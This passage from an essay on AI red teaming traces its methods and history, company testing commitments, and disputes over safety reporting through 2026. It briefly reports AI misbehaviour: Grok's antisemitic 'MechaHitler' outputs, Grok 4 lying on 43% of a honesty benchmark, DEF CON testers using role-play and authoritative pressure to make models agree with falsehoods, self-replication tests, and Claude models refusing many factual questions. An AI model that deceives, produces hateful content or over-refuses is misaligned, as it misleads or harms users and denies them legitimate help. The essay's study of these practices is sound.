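Perez and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, replaced the human attackers with a language model. Their method has three steps. One model writes test questions, the chatbot under test answers them, and a third program, a classifier, flags the answers that seem harmful. In the simplest version, the researchers merely asked the first model to continue a list of questions to ask someone. It produced 500,000 questions, and the classifier flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's replies as offensive, or 3.7%. (An industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, later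 gave 500,000 as the number of questions that drew offensive replies.)

Perez and colleagues then trained the attacking model by rewarding it whenever the chatbot replied offensively. One version succeeded more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", for example, asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. A high success rate may therefore reflect a single fault found thousands of times, and testers who want to find many different faults may have to accept a lower success rate.

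This method depends heavily on the classifier. If it wrongly flagged just 1% of harmless replies, nearly 5,000 of the 18,444 would be false alarms, and it could also miss whole categories of harm. But the program tried kinds of questions that people had not, and mostly found innocent ones that led to bad answers. In the simplest automated version, 2.3% of the questions were themselves offensive, compared with 36% in an earlier collection by paid human attackers. Other prompts showed that the chatbot sometimes gave out real phone numbers, including those of hospitals, as its own.

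### Expert red teaming and the GPT-4 system card

Experts can judge answers that crowdworkers cannot. OpenAI had already used experts to test DALL-E 2, an image generator, and in August 2022 it began recruiting them for GPT-4, from fields such as chemistry, nuclear risk, law, education and disinformation. They probed early versions of the model with their own questions. OpenAI changed the model in response to their findings, then had them test it again. The Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* gives the number of people recruited as 41. OpenAI's own account, appended to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), gives the number of experts as more than 50, perhaps because it includes people who advised in other ways.

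The experts put the same questions about weapons to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. In some cases GPT-4 shortened the research by several hours with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI noted that information alone is not enough to build such a weapon, since the materials and equipment are hard to get. It also arranged for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, to test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The center concluded that the model probably could not yet.

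The experts' findings also helped OpenAI decide which automated tests to build. Once people had discovered a kind of fault, a fixed test could then measure how often it occurred in each new version. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for forbidden content.

OpenAI called the published account a system card, and credited both model cards and earlier system cards as inspiration. It ran to dozens of pages and covered both the model and the usage rules, access controls and monitoring around it. OpenAI admitted that its experts were mostly highly educated people with ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that this probably affected which risks they looked for. It had also asked forecasters how the launch might speed up a race between developers and so weaken safety standards. They predicted that waiting another six months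 would reduce this risk. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work, and it released GPT-4 in March 2023 without the further delay.

OpenAI went on to publish system cards regularly. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists later ones for the image generator DALL-E 3 and the model GPT-4o, among others.

Microsoft tested the same model separately because it planned to build GPT-4 into its search engine, Bing. More than 20 of its staff first explored the model on its own. As Microsoft developed the product, more than 50 attacked it in weekly rounds and found risks that had not appeared in the model alone. These rounds missed some problems, or Microsoft did not fix all the ones they found. In February 2023 the *New York Times* published an article by Kevin Roose about a conversation with Bing's chatbot that had left him "deeply unsettled".

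### What AI kept and what it dropped

These exercises kept the adversarial search for faults, and OpenAI and Microsoft also kept the cycle of attacking, repairing and attacking again. The exercises left out most of the other customs of military and computer security red teaming.

Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on red teaming in computer security. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, and none of the security papers did. None of the AI papers described the stage before an attack, when the two sides agree on the rules. This omission probably exaggerates the difference in practice, because a company can sign a contract with its testers without mentioning it in a paper. Even so, people learning from the published AI work would not learn that such agreements are customary.

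The early chatbot exercises often had no defined adversary. Anthropic asked its workers to elicit any kind of bad behaviour, without imagining a particular attacker, whereas OpenAI's staff had imagined particular attackers for GPT-2 three years earlier. Anthropic also did not pay bounties. It paid most workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations, whether or not they found anything, which helps to explain their use of templates. A bounty would have rewarded new flaws but not the many honest attempts that failed, and a record of failed attempts helps measure how safe a model is.

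Disclosure was the hardest custom to transfer. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that researchers had no shared norms for releasing red-team results and that most organisations had strong reasons to keep them private. They listed bad press among the drawbacks of publishing their own data. They consulted some academics and people at three other companies before publishing the data, and said they would have preferred to discuss the decision in a neutral forum.

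Many flaws in AI models also have no known fix. Coordinated disclosure assumes that the maker will repair the flaw during the waiting period. If the maker cannot, publication may give attackers a working method. Computer security has a few such cases, including Spectre, a family of processor flaws, but Sinha and colleagues regard them as exceptions. They also describe a case where better coordination might have helped. Researchers found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which patched it, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

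AI red teaming also borrowed from content moderation, the work of deciding which posts to remove from social media. Ganguli and colleagues interviewed content moderation professionals before they began red teaming. On the professionals' advice, Anthropic warned workers about disturbing material and let them avoid topics that upset them. Singh and colleagues consider content moderation and hacking the two main origins of public red teaming of chatbots. This background helps explain why red teamers disagree about what red teaming is.

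### The dispute over the word

Security professionals have complained that AI developers use the term "red teaming" without adopting the practice. One told Singh and colleagues that when AI teams test for fairness or transparency, people in security respond that "that's not really red-teaming". Another said, "My job as a red-teamer was not to attack models", and described the job as telling an organisation that it needed a risk assessment. CSET has also said that typing hostile prompts into a chatbot is closer to stress testing than to a simulated break-in, and leaves out risks such as theft of the model.

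The critics disagree about how AI red teaming should change. Sinha and colleagues call the imitation of real adversaries the defining feature of red teaming, and want AI testers to do more of it. Majumdar and colleagues think computer security had already made the practice too adversarial. They want to revive the older military habit of questioning a plan from the start, which for AI would include asking whether a problem needs AI at all. They think a company that calls in a red team only when the model is finished has missed most of the benefit. Sinha and colleagues' proposal would be easier to adopt, since a company could hire experienced security teams and train them in AI. Majumdar and colleagues' proposal would require managers to let a red team challenge a product before they had committed to it.

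People who defend the broader use of the word reply that AI can do harm when there is no attacker. Some versions of GPT-4 hedged when asked whether women should be allowed to vote, and DeepMind's chatbot could mistakenly send callers to a hospital's phone line. Imitating a criminal gang is not a natural way to find either fault. Testers need to know which answers would hurt or mislead ordinary people, which security training does not teach. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that "nobody knows how to red-team for normal users".

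Sinha and colleagues answer that a single system can have both kinds of fault, and that an attacker will use whichever is easiest to exploit. This is a strong argument for putting both kinds of tester on one team, but a weaker one for applying security methods to harms that involve no attacker. For some of those harms, Sinha and colleagues themselves advise bringing in psychologists or sociologists. Singh and colleagues prefer to keep a variety of methods, partly because military red teams were valuable for working outside standard procedures.

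OpenAI conceded part of the critics' case in a footnote to the GPT-4 system card. To avoid giving false assurance, it was looking for clearer terms, but it would use "red team" for simplicity. Others settled on broad definitions. *STAR* (2024) uses "red teaming" for any method that probes a system adversarially, and adopts the Frontier Model Forum's definition, which covers harmful abilities and outputs as well as threats to infrastructure. Such a broad definition lets specialists in chemistry, bias and network security all take part. It also meant that when leading developers promised the White House in July 2023 to red-team their models, anything from a few days of typing prompts to a year of expert attacks could fulfill the promise.

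## Public promises to test, 2023 and 2024

At the start of 2023, only a few developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, had published accounts of red teaming their language models. About eighteen months later, 23 companies had promised governments that they would red-team theirs. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 companies that made this promise to the White House and 16 that made a similar one at a summit in Seoul. Nine companies are on both lists.

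### What experts thought companies should do

Experts on AI safety already agreed that companies should use outside red teams. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked 92 of them between 26 April and 8 May 2023 how far they agreed with 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do. These labs are companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is at least as good as people at a wide range of mental tasks. Of the 51 who replied, about half worked at such companies, and most of the others worked in academia, think tanks or non-profits.

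One statement was that these companies should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. All but one of the people who answered (98%) agreed, and the average response was 1.8 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Tests for dangerous abilities had equally broad support.

Company employees supported the statements more strongly than the others did. Their answers averaged 1.54 across all 50 statements, compared with 1.36 for people at think tanks and non-profits and 1.16 for academics. So the ideas had support inside the industry as well as outside it. But Schuett and colleagues had chosen people with a record in safety and governance, and they admit that they probably favoured people they already knew of. Engineers who work on other problems, such as making models faster, might have answered differently.

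Support was weaker for practices that involved rivals. It averaged 0.7 for having companies scrutinise one another and 0.4 for notifying other companies before a release. About 14% disagreed that a company should treat an update like a new model, a rule that would close the "minor update" loophole.

Schuett and colleagues suspected that their abstract wording had raised agreement. Experts could all favour external red teams while imagining very different numbers of testers and kinds of access. Schuett and colleagues still called the high agreement "a feature, not a bug", because people could work out the details later for practices that already had support. They described a path in which companies try out different practices, best practices emerge, standards bodies draw on them, and legislators turn the standards into law.

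### The White House commitments

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight commitments that seven companies made in July 2023. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their first commitment was to red-team new models, using both their own staff and independent experts. They promised to give "significant attention" to five areas:

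- biological, chemical and radiological weapons
- cyberattacks
- the use of tools and control of physical systems
- models' ability to copy themselves
- societal risks such as bias

They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, as bug bounty programmes do, and to publish reports on major new models, including the results of adversarial tests.

Some of these companies were only promising to continue red teaming. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) noted that many AI companies already did it. But because the promises were public, each of the seven companies now had some reason to expect the other six to test, as a norm requires, and journalists and officials could quote the promises back to the companies.

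The promise applied only to models more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, so it covered no model then on the market. The wording doesn't specify whether "current" meant July 2023 or the time of each release. If it meant July 2023, the promise would soon cover most companies' best models, but if it meant the time of each release, a company in second place could release new models for years without the promise applying.

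In September eight more companies joined: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Few of them built frontier models, so the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the version for this group, applies the promise to any model more powerful than the company's own best. These companies had to consider the five risk areas only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", so the maker of an image generator, for example, would not have to test whether the model could copy itself. Apple signed in July 2024.

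Neither version specifies how many people should attack a model, how long they should spend or what a company must do if they succeed. The government also appointed nobody to check compliance. Officials called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues came into force. Some outside supporters agreed. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, called the commitments a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation.

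The companies had also promised to set up or join a forum for developing shared standards. That same month Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, which Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Safety staff at rival companies could now share information about risks and write guidance together. This gave them a useful way to develop shared expectations, though only among the largest companies.

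### The public red-teaming event at DEF CON

In August 2023 several of these companies let the public attack their models at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. The White House had announced the event in May, and its science office helped design it. According to the Business Wire press release *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people tested models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. Scale AI built the testing platform, and Microsoft also took part.

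Participants competed in challenges on 21 topics, from cybersecurity to misinformation and human rights. They held over 17,000 conversations in two and a half days, or about eight each. In a summary reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the organisers described the most successful tactics as hard to distinguish from ordinary use. Participants asked a model to play a role or write a story, or they spoke with authority about a subject until the model agreed with something false. The organisers concluded that innocent users could accidentally get false answers in the same way. This supports the argument that red teaming should cover harms that involve no attacker.

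The results could not show which company had done the best job, because some companies had supplied research models with little safety training and others complete systems with extra filters. The published conversations also did not name the company behind each model, so no company had to answer for a poor result.

Mislove (2023), writing for the White House science office in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, said the event had "helped to create norms" for continuous testing by outsiders. The office had helped to plan the event, and this was an early assessment, made while the organisers were still analysing the data. But the event did make it easier for companies to accept outside testing. A company that lets strangers attack its model in public risks embarrassment, especially if no other company does the same. Eight companies took part together, so in terms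 of Granovetter's model, none of them had to go first.

The organisers held a more demanding second event in 2024. They asked participants to find major flaws that the model card had missed, as Shea-Blymyer explains in *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* welcomed the greater attention to process and rigour.

### The Seoul commitments and safety frameworks

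In October 2023, shortly before hosting an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the British government published more detailed advice. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described nine practices for developers. One was to test models at several points during development and again after release, using outside evaluators as well as staff. Another was "responsible capability scaling", in which a company decides in advance what it will do if its models become dangerous. The practices were voluntary, but the government asked leading companies to publish their own policies. Wang and colleagues note that other researchers then scored companies against the recommendations.

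A company that practises responsible capability scaling publishes a safety framework in which it names a dangerous ability, such as helping an untrained person to make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for how much help would be serious. It then tests new models for that ability. If a model reaches the threshold, the company has to add safeguards before release, perhaps by blocking related requests and protecting the model better against theft. If the safeguards are not good enough, the company does not release the model.

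Anthropic published a framework for managing severe risks from its models in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. In May 2024, at the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to publish one. Seven of them had not signed the White House commitments: Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Zhipu from China, and Elon Musk's xAI. All 16 agreed to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised internal and external red teaming, as the White House signatories had. By March 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had counted 12 companies with published frameworks.

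Unlike the earlier White House commitments, the frameworks set consequences for bad test results. But each company chose its own thresholds and could change them, and some later weakened their frameworks.

### How well companies kept their promises

Wang and colleagues checked whether companies had kept their White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taken from the commitments' wording, and scored all 16 companies on each. A company got a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the others by discussion.

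The average company scored about 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%), and Apple lowest, with four (13%). The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September averaged about 45%. The later group had slightly less time, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's usual practices were closer to the commitments. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, though they were also among the companies with the most money to spend on testing.

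The average score for red teaming was only 35%. Each company was scored on three indicators, and Microsoft met one of them, which gave it 33%. It got the point for internal red teaming because it has a team that looks for safety and security faults in its newest models. It got no point for external red teaming, which requires a company to describe what its independent experts do. Microsoft reported that it was building up outside capacity but did not make clear whether outsiders had attacked its models. The third indicator is whether testing covers all five risk areas from the July commitments. Microsoft missed it because its testing tools covered many risks but not models' ability to copy themselves.

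| Companies | Internal | External | All five risk areas | Red-teaming score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Google, Meta, Nvidia | 1 | 1 | 0 | 67% |
| Amazon, Microsoft | 1 | 0 | 0 | 33% |
| Cohere, Scale AI, Stability AI | 0 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Palantir, Salesforce | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Together the companies earned 17 of a possible 48 points, which gives the 35%.

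Because each indicator is all or nothing, some of the scores are odd. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones but got no points, because it had not made clear which risks the internal ones covered or how it organised the external ones. IBM got no points for red teaming either, yet it got one under a different commitment for publishing red-teaming results. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI each got the point for external red teaming just for taking part in the DEF CON event. Scale AI built the platform for the event, and none of the eight models was its own. Without these four points, the average for red teaming would be 27%.

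Some scores are probably too low. Wang and colleagues gave Amazon no point for external red teaming because they found no evidence of it, but elsewhere they note that Amazon reported doing some. They also scored every company against the July list of risks, although the September group had promised to cover only the relevant ones. This probably made little difference, since most of that group had published almost nothing about which risks they tested. Wang and colleagues found no evidence of red teaming by Palantir, but as far as they knew, Palantir did not develop frontier models, so its promise may never have applied to anything.

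The main limitation is that a company that tested thoroughly but published nothing would score zero, the same as one that did no testing. Wang and colleagues point out that companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence, and that for some commitments, such as protecting models from theft, publishing too much could be risky. This excuse is weaker for red teaming, because the companies also promised to disclose their red-teaming procedures as part of that commitment, so one that tested a new frontier model in secret kept only part of its promise.

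However, Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model, even when the commitments might not have covered it. For Microsoft they chose Phi-4, a small model that was arguably less powerful overall than GPT-4 and so not covered by the July commitments.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which helps to sell them, but only five reported the results of adversarial testing.

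The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed anything. OpenAI and Anthropic, the only companies with full marks for red teaming, had both published red-teaming work before making their promises. Nobody had scored the 16 companies in early 2023, so there are no earlier results to compare with.

### The charge of "security theater"

Other critics doubted the promise would mean much even if every company kept it. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues compared six red-teaming exercises, including tests of GPT-4 and Bing's chatbot and the DEF CON event, and reviewed 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red teaming should cover or who should do it. Experts sometimes had six or seven months to attack a model, while members of the public had less than an hour. About two-thirds of the papers dealt only with harms that people define differently,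 such as hate speech, and left out those that nearly everyone would condemn, such as leaking private data.

There was no standard for reporting either. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and outsiders often could not tell whether the developer had fixed what the testers found. All six exercises revealed problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model.

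Feffer and colleagues argue that offering red teaming as the answer to every worry about AI comes close to "security theater", which reassures people without making them much safer. Their criticism covers governments as well as companies. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 mentions red teaming eight times, but they found its definition too vague to show what testers should look for or who should deal with the results. A company could announce that it had red-teamed a model, give no details and treat the exercise as a stamp of approval. Even companies experienced in red teaming asked the government for more concrete guidance.

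This criticism is more limited than the phrase "security theater" suggests. Feffer and colleagues accept that red teaming in every exercise exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, and they call red teaming necessary but perhaps insufficient. No developer cancelled a release, but this is weak evidence against red teaming, since a developer can also respond by repairing the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Five of the six exercises were on models that already existed when the first companies made their promises, so those five cannot show what the promises achieved.

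The criticism of reporting is stronger, because outsiders cannot judge how thorough the testing was unless a company publishes what its testers tried and what it left unfixed. By the end of 2024, only five of the 16 companies had published results.

One reply to Feffer and colleagues is that even a vague promise sets a minimum, which people can make more precise later. Schuett and colleagues defended the broad wording of their survey this way. A company that has promised external red teaming can still argue about how much testing is enough, but it cannot easily argue that outsiders shouldn't test its models at all.

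Some later promises were more precise. The companies at Seoul agreed to set thresholds, which was not part of the earlier White House commitments. Wang and colleagues also cite promises about sexual images that the White House obtained in 2024, in which companies took on different duties to suit their businesses.

But the promise to red-team did not become more precise. The Seoul version still set no minimum for the number of testers, their time or their access. Feffer and colleagues want official guidance on these matters. This is close to the later steps that Schuett and colleagues described, so the two groups disagree mostly about the period before such guidance exists. If officials treat a vague promise as a reason to wait, the effort needed to meet it may stay very low. Wang and colleagues, in their scoring, gave Cohere the same point for external red teaming for a few days at DEF CON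 as they gave OpenAI for setting up a network of outside experts.

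## What holds companies to testing and what loosens it, 2025 to mid-2026

On 9 July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released its most powerful model, Grok 4, without a system card. Within about a week, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI by name. This criticism is the clearest case so far of people in the industry trying to enforce a testing norm on a competitor.

xAI had never signed the White House commitments. At Seoul, however, it had promised to disclose what its models could do and how it assessed their risks, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out. The company was already in trouble that week because an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk and his team did not mention this in their hour-long launch, according to Axios (2025), in *xAI debuts Grok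 4*.

Boaz Barak of OpenAI was reluctant to comment on a competitor, but called the affair "completely irresponsible" and complained that xAI had published no system card or safety tests. He named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek as developers that do. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch "reckless" and a break with "industry best practices". Al-Sibai quotes both in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified*. Barak and Marks appealed to what others in the industry did, as Bicchieri's account of norms would predict. Barak would have had no reason to mention DeepSeek if he had merely thought it wrong to release an undocumented model.

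Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities, but he gave no results. If that is right, xAI broke an expectation about reporting but perhaps none about testing. Marks wondered which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly, and nobody outside the company could tell.

Users soon found that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions. When they asked for its surname, it searched the internet and found jokes about "MechaHitler". xAI changed the model's standing instructions and published the changes.

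xAI published its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) on 20 August, six weeks after releasing the model. The card reports that Grok 4 answered almost none of several thousand harmful requests, even when testers tried to get round its safeguards. But the model lied on 43% of the questions in MASK, a benchmark that puts a model under pressure to lie and compares its answer with the belief it expresses in a neutral setting. It also scored up to 71% on the text questions of a virology test, against 22% for human experts. xAI had not tested for help with radiological or nuclear weapons, and it mentioned outside tests of the model's hacking ability without naming the tester. The results were for the versions available to customers when the card appeared, so they do not show what xAI had tested before the 9 July release.

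After that, xAI published cards regularly. The next, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), came six days later. In September, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) stated that the company had evaluated the model's safety before release. Others followed in November 2025 and April 2026. The April card used a modified version of MASK, so its result is hard to compare with the 43% for Grok 4. xAI said the card for a later model, Grok 4.6, was primarily meant to describe the model's abilities, though it also included safety tests.

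The timing suggests that criticism helped change xAI's behaviour, but EU law may also have contributed. Legal duties for such models began to apply in the EU in August 2025, and xAI noted that its card covered the versions sold there.

### Google and OpenAI had gaps of their own

Barak and Marks worked for or alongside companies with imperfect records. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 with claims about its benchmark scores but no model card. Three weeks later it published a six-page card. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quote Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, who called the card "meager". Bankston thought Google might not have finished its safety tests, because the card lacked red-teaming results.

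Google denied breaking any promise, saying that the model was only a "preview" and that a fuller report would come with the final version, which it published in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of a breach of trust. They asked it to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public could use it (Nolan 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google answered that Britain's AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested the model, but it had given the institute access only after the March release.

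OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3, beat it on many benchmarks. But Kahn and Nolan observed that OpenAI was also advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than the earlier GPT-4o, which did have a safety report. The White House commitments did not settle whether OpenAI had committed to publishing one for GPT-4.1, because they referred ambiguously to the "current industry frontier". GPT-4.1 was probably ahead of the frontier in July 2023, when the commitments were made, but behind it in April 2025.

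Google disputed whether it had fully released its model, and OpenAI disputed whether its model was important enough to need a report. Neither company argued that developers should be free to release frontier models without one. Bicchieri's roof-menders similarly avoided a norm by staying out of the situation it covered. Such excuses are evidence that a norm exists, but they are easy to make, and a company can reuse them.

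Marks conceded that Google and OpenAI "have issues", but argued that they at least did something to assess safety before release and documented what they found. That distinction is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro but weaker for GPT-4.1, which had no such document. Once an OpenAI researcher had publicly attacked a rival for having no system card, it became more awkward for OpenAI to omit its next one, even if the critics could be called hypocritical.

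### When testing pays

A simple condition helps to explain these choices. A company that considers only its own interests will test a model and report the results if

B + pS > T + D

B is what the company itself gains from testing and reporting. S is the sanction others would impose on it for skipping them, p is the chance that they would impose it, and pS is the expected sanction. T is the cost of the tests, and D is what the company loses by delaying the release.

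Suppose a company would gain $20 million from testing, by finding faults early and reassuring cautious customers. If it skips the tests, it has a 30% chance of losing $50 million in business and staff, which is an expected sanction of $15 million. Testing is therefore worth $35 million to the company. The tests cost $10 million, plus $10 million for each week of delay, so the company will accept a delay of two weeks but not three. If critics were certain to notice and act, the expected sanction would rise to $50 million, and the company would accept five weeks. These figures are invented, but they show that sanctions can affect how thoroughly a company tests as well as whether it tests at all.

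Two of the terms, S and D, depend on what other companies do. S is larger when every rival publishes a card, because a company that doesn't publish one stands out. D is larger when rivals release models without waiting. This is one reason a company might have a threshold of the kind Granovetter described, and test only if enough others do.

A company may also run tests without reporting the results. By then it has already spent T, and writing up the results takes little extra effort, but publishing poor results may hurt the company more than criticism of its silence would. Stronger penalties for missing reports encourage companies to publish, though harsh treatment of anyone who reports bad results discourages it.

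### Faults, customers and staff

Testing benefits a company most directly by finding faults before its customers do. A tester could have discovered Grok 4's surname problem with one question. xAI had to apologize for the earlier "MechaHitler" posts. In a letter to Musk that Senator Hickenlooper's office published, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), legislators complained that the chatbot had repeated one neo-Nazi trope over 100 times in an hour.

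This benefit is smaller for software than for many other products. A carmaker that misses a fault may have to recall thousands of cars, whereas xAI could edit the instructions on its own servers. But a quick repair can't undo every harm; CNN (2026) reported a global backlash after Grok generated nonconsensual pornographic images of women and children for weeks before xAI stopped it.

Business customers can apply pressure more quietly. Microsoft sells access to Grok 4 through its cloud service, and its product page, *Grok 4* (2025), includes a warning that is unusual for a sales document. Microsoft's own tests had found the model "less aligned" than others it offered this way, with a higher risk of harmful content. Microsoft advised customers to run their own evaluations before using the model in a product and referred them to xAI's card. Microsoft still sold the model, so the sanction was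 limited to a warning and some extra work for buyers.

Software developers who might build on Grok had similar concerns. Willison (2025), who writes about programming with language models, noted the missing model card and warned that xAI would lose developers' trust through its "self-inflicted mistakes". Insurance played no visible part in the disputes over Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4.1, although an insurer covering an AI company's liability would have reason to ask for test results and charge more if they were poor.

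Employees could be a stronger check, because frontier developers compete for a small number of skilled researchers, but the evidence is mixed. In February 2026, CNN reported an unusual number of departures from xAI and tension elsewhere between researchers worried about safety and executives eager for revenue. But people leave for many reasons, and a company that loses its critics may find it easier to skip tests. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

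Staff can also object without leaving, if they feel safe to do so. Of nine companies the institute examined, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Critics may fear for their jobs. According to CNN, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired a top safety executive, Ryan Beiermeister, after she opposed an "adult mode" that would allow pornography on ChatGPT. The order of events does not prove that OpenAI fired her for objecting.

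### Public grades

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the best-known comparison of companies' safety practices. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. Five of the companies also answered a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six area scores to get an overall score, on a scale where 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C.

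Testing falls mainly under risk assessment, which has six indicators, including tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing before release and bug bounties.

| Company | Risk assessment | Overall grade | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D− | 0.87 |
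| xAI | D− | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | 0.33 |

Even the leaders had large gaps in their testing. None of the nine had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm. Almost none had an independent review of its safety evaluations. Developers often paid their outside testers, who usually depended on the developers' goodwill for access. OpenAI disclosed that its own staff had been using a model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it.

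Two of the companies with an F for risk assessment, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), had promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework. Two years later, the institute found that neither had.

The low grades partly reflect who gave them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the institute has long called for aggressive action on AI risk, and that panel members such as Stuart Russell and David Krueger share its concerns. A less worried panel would probably have graded every company higher, though the order might have changed less. Some indicators favour companies that agree with the institute, such as whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence and whether it answered the institute's survey. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights, because their customers can add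 their own safety controls.

Small differences in score mean little. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and outsiders cannot see how much the experts disagreed because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The institute also relies mostly on what companies publish, so, like Wang and colleagues, it cannot give credit for tests that a company keeps secret.

It is harder to judge whether the grades change anything. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and he took the number of replies as a sign that they cared, though he has an obvious interest in thinking so. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller framework, but approaching legal deadlines in America and Europe may also have prompted it. Grades put little pressure on a company that does not mind a bad one. xAI fell from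 fourth to seventh and, for the first time since the first edition, did not answer the survey.

### When rivals test each other

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests that each had run on the other's models. Each company had relaxed some of its usual safeguards for the other, so that the testers could examine how the models themselves behaved.

Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than o3 or Anthropic's Claude models to help with simulated misuse, including requests about weapons and terrorist attacks. OpenAI had not provided this information when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. As a result, the models made few false statements but were less useful.

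In the survey by Schuett and colleagues two years earlier, experts had been fairly unenthusiastic about having companies scrutinise one another. A rival has the skill to find faults and a motive to publish them, which raises the expected penalty for careless work, but it also has a motive to exaggerate. Here each company could respond to criticism with its own, which may have kept both fair but could also have made them lenient.

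The exercise was voluntary and covered models already on sale, so it could not have delayed a release. Testing a rival's model before launch would be much riskier for the rival, because the results might cost it weeks of sales and would reveal its plans.

### Release dates and the pledges to pause

Delaying a release hurts a company most when its rivals keep releasing models. Bankston blamed Google's thin model card on a "race to the bottom" as companies rushed to market. A model may also be outdated before thorough testing ends. When Anthropic (2026) announced a new version of its safety framework, it said it had supported a large laboratory trial to test whether its models increased biological risks. The results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

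A promise to stop developing a model until it is safe is especially burdensome, because the delay has no fixed end. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such promises. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat in particular had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

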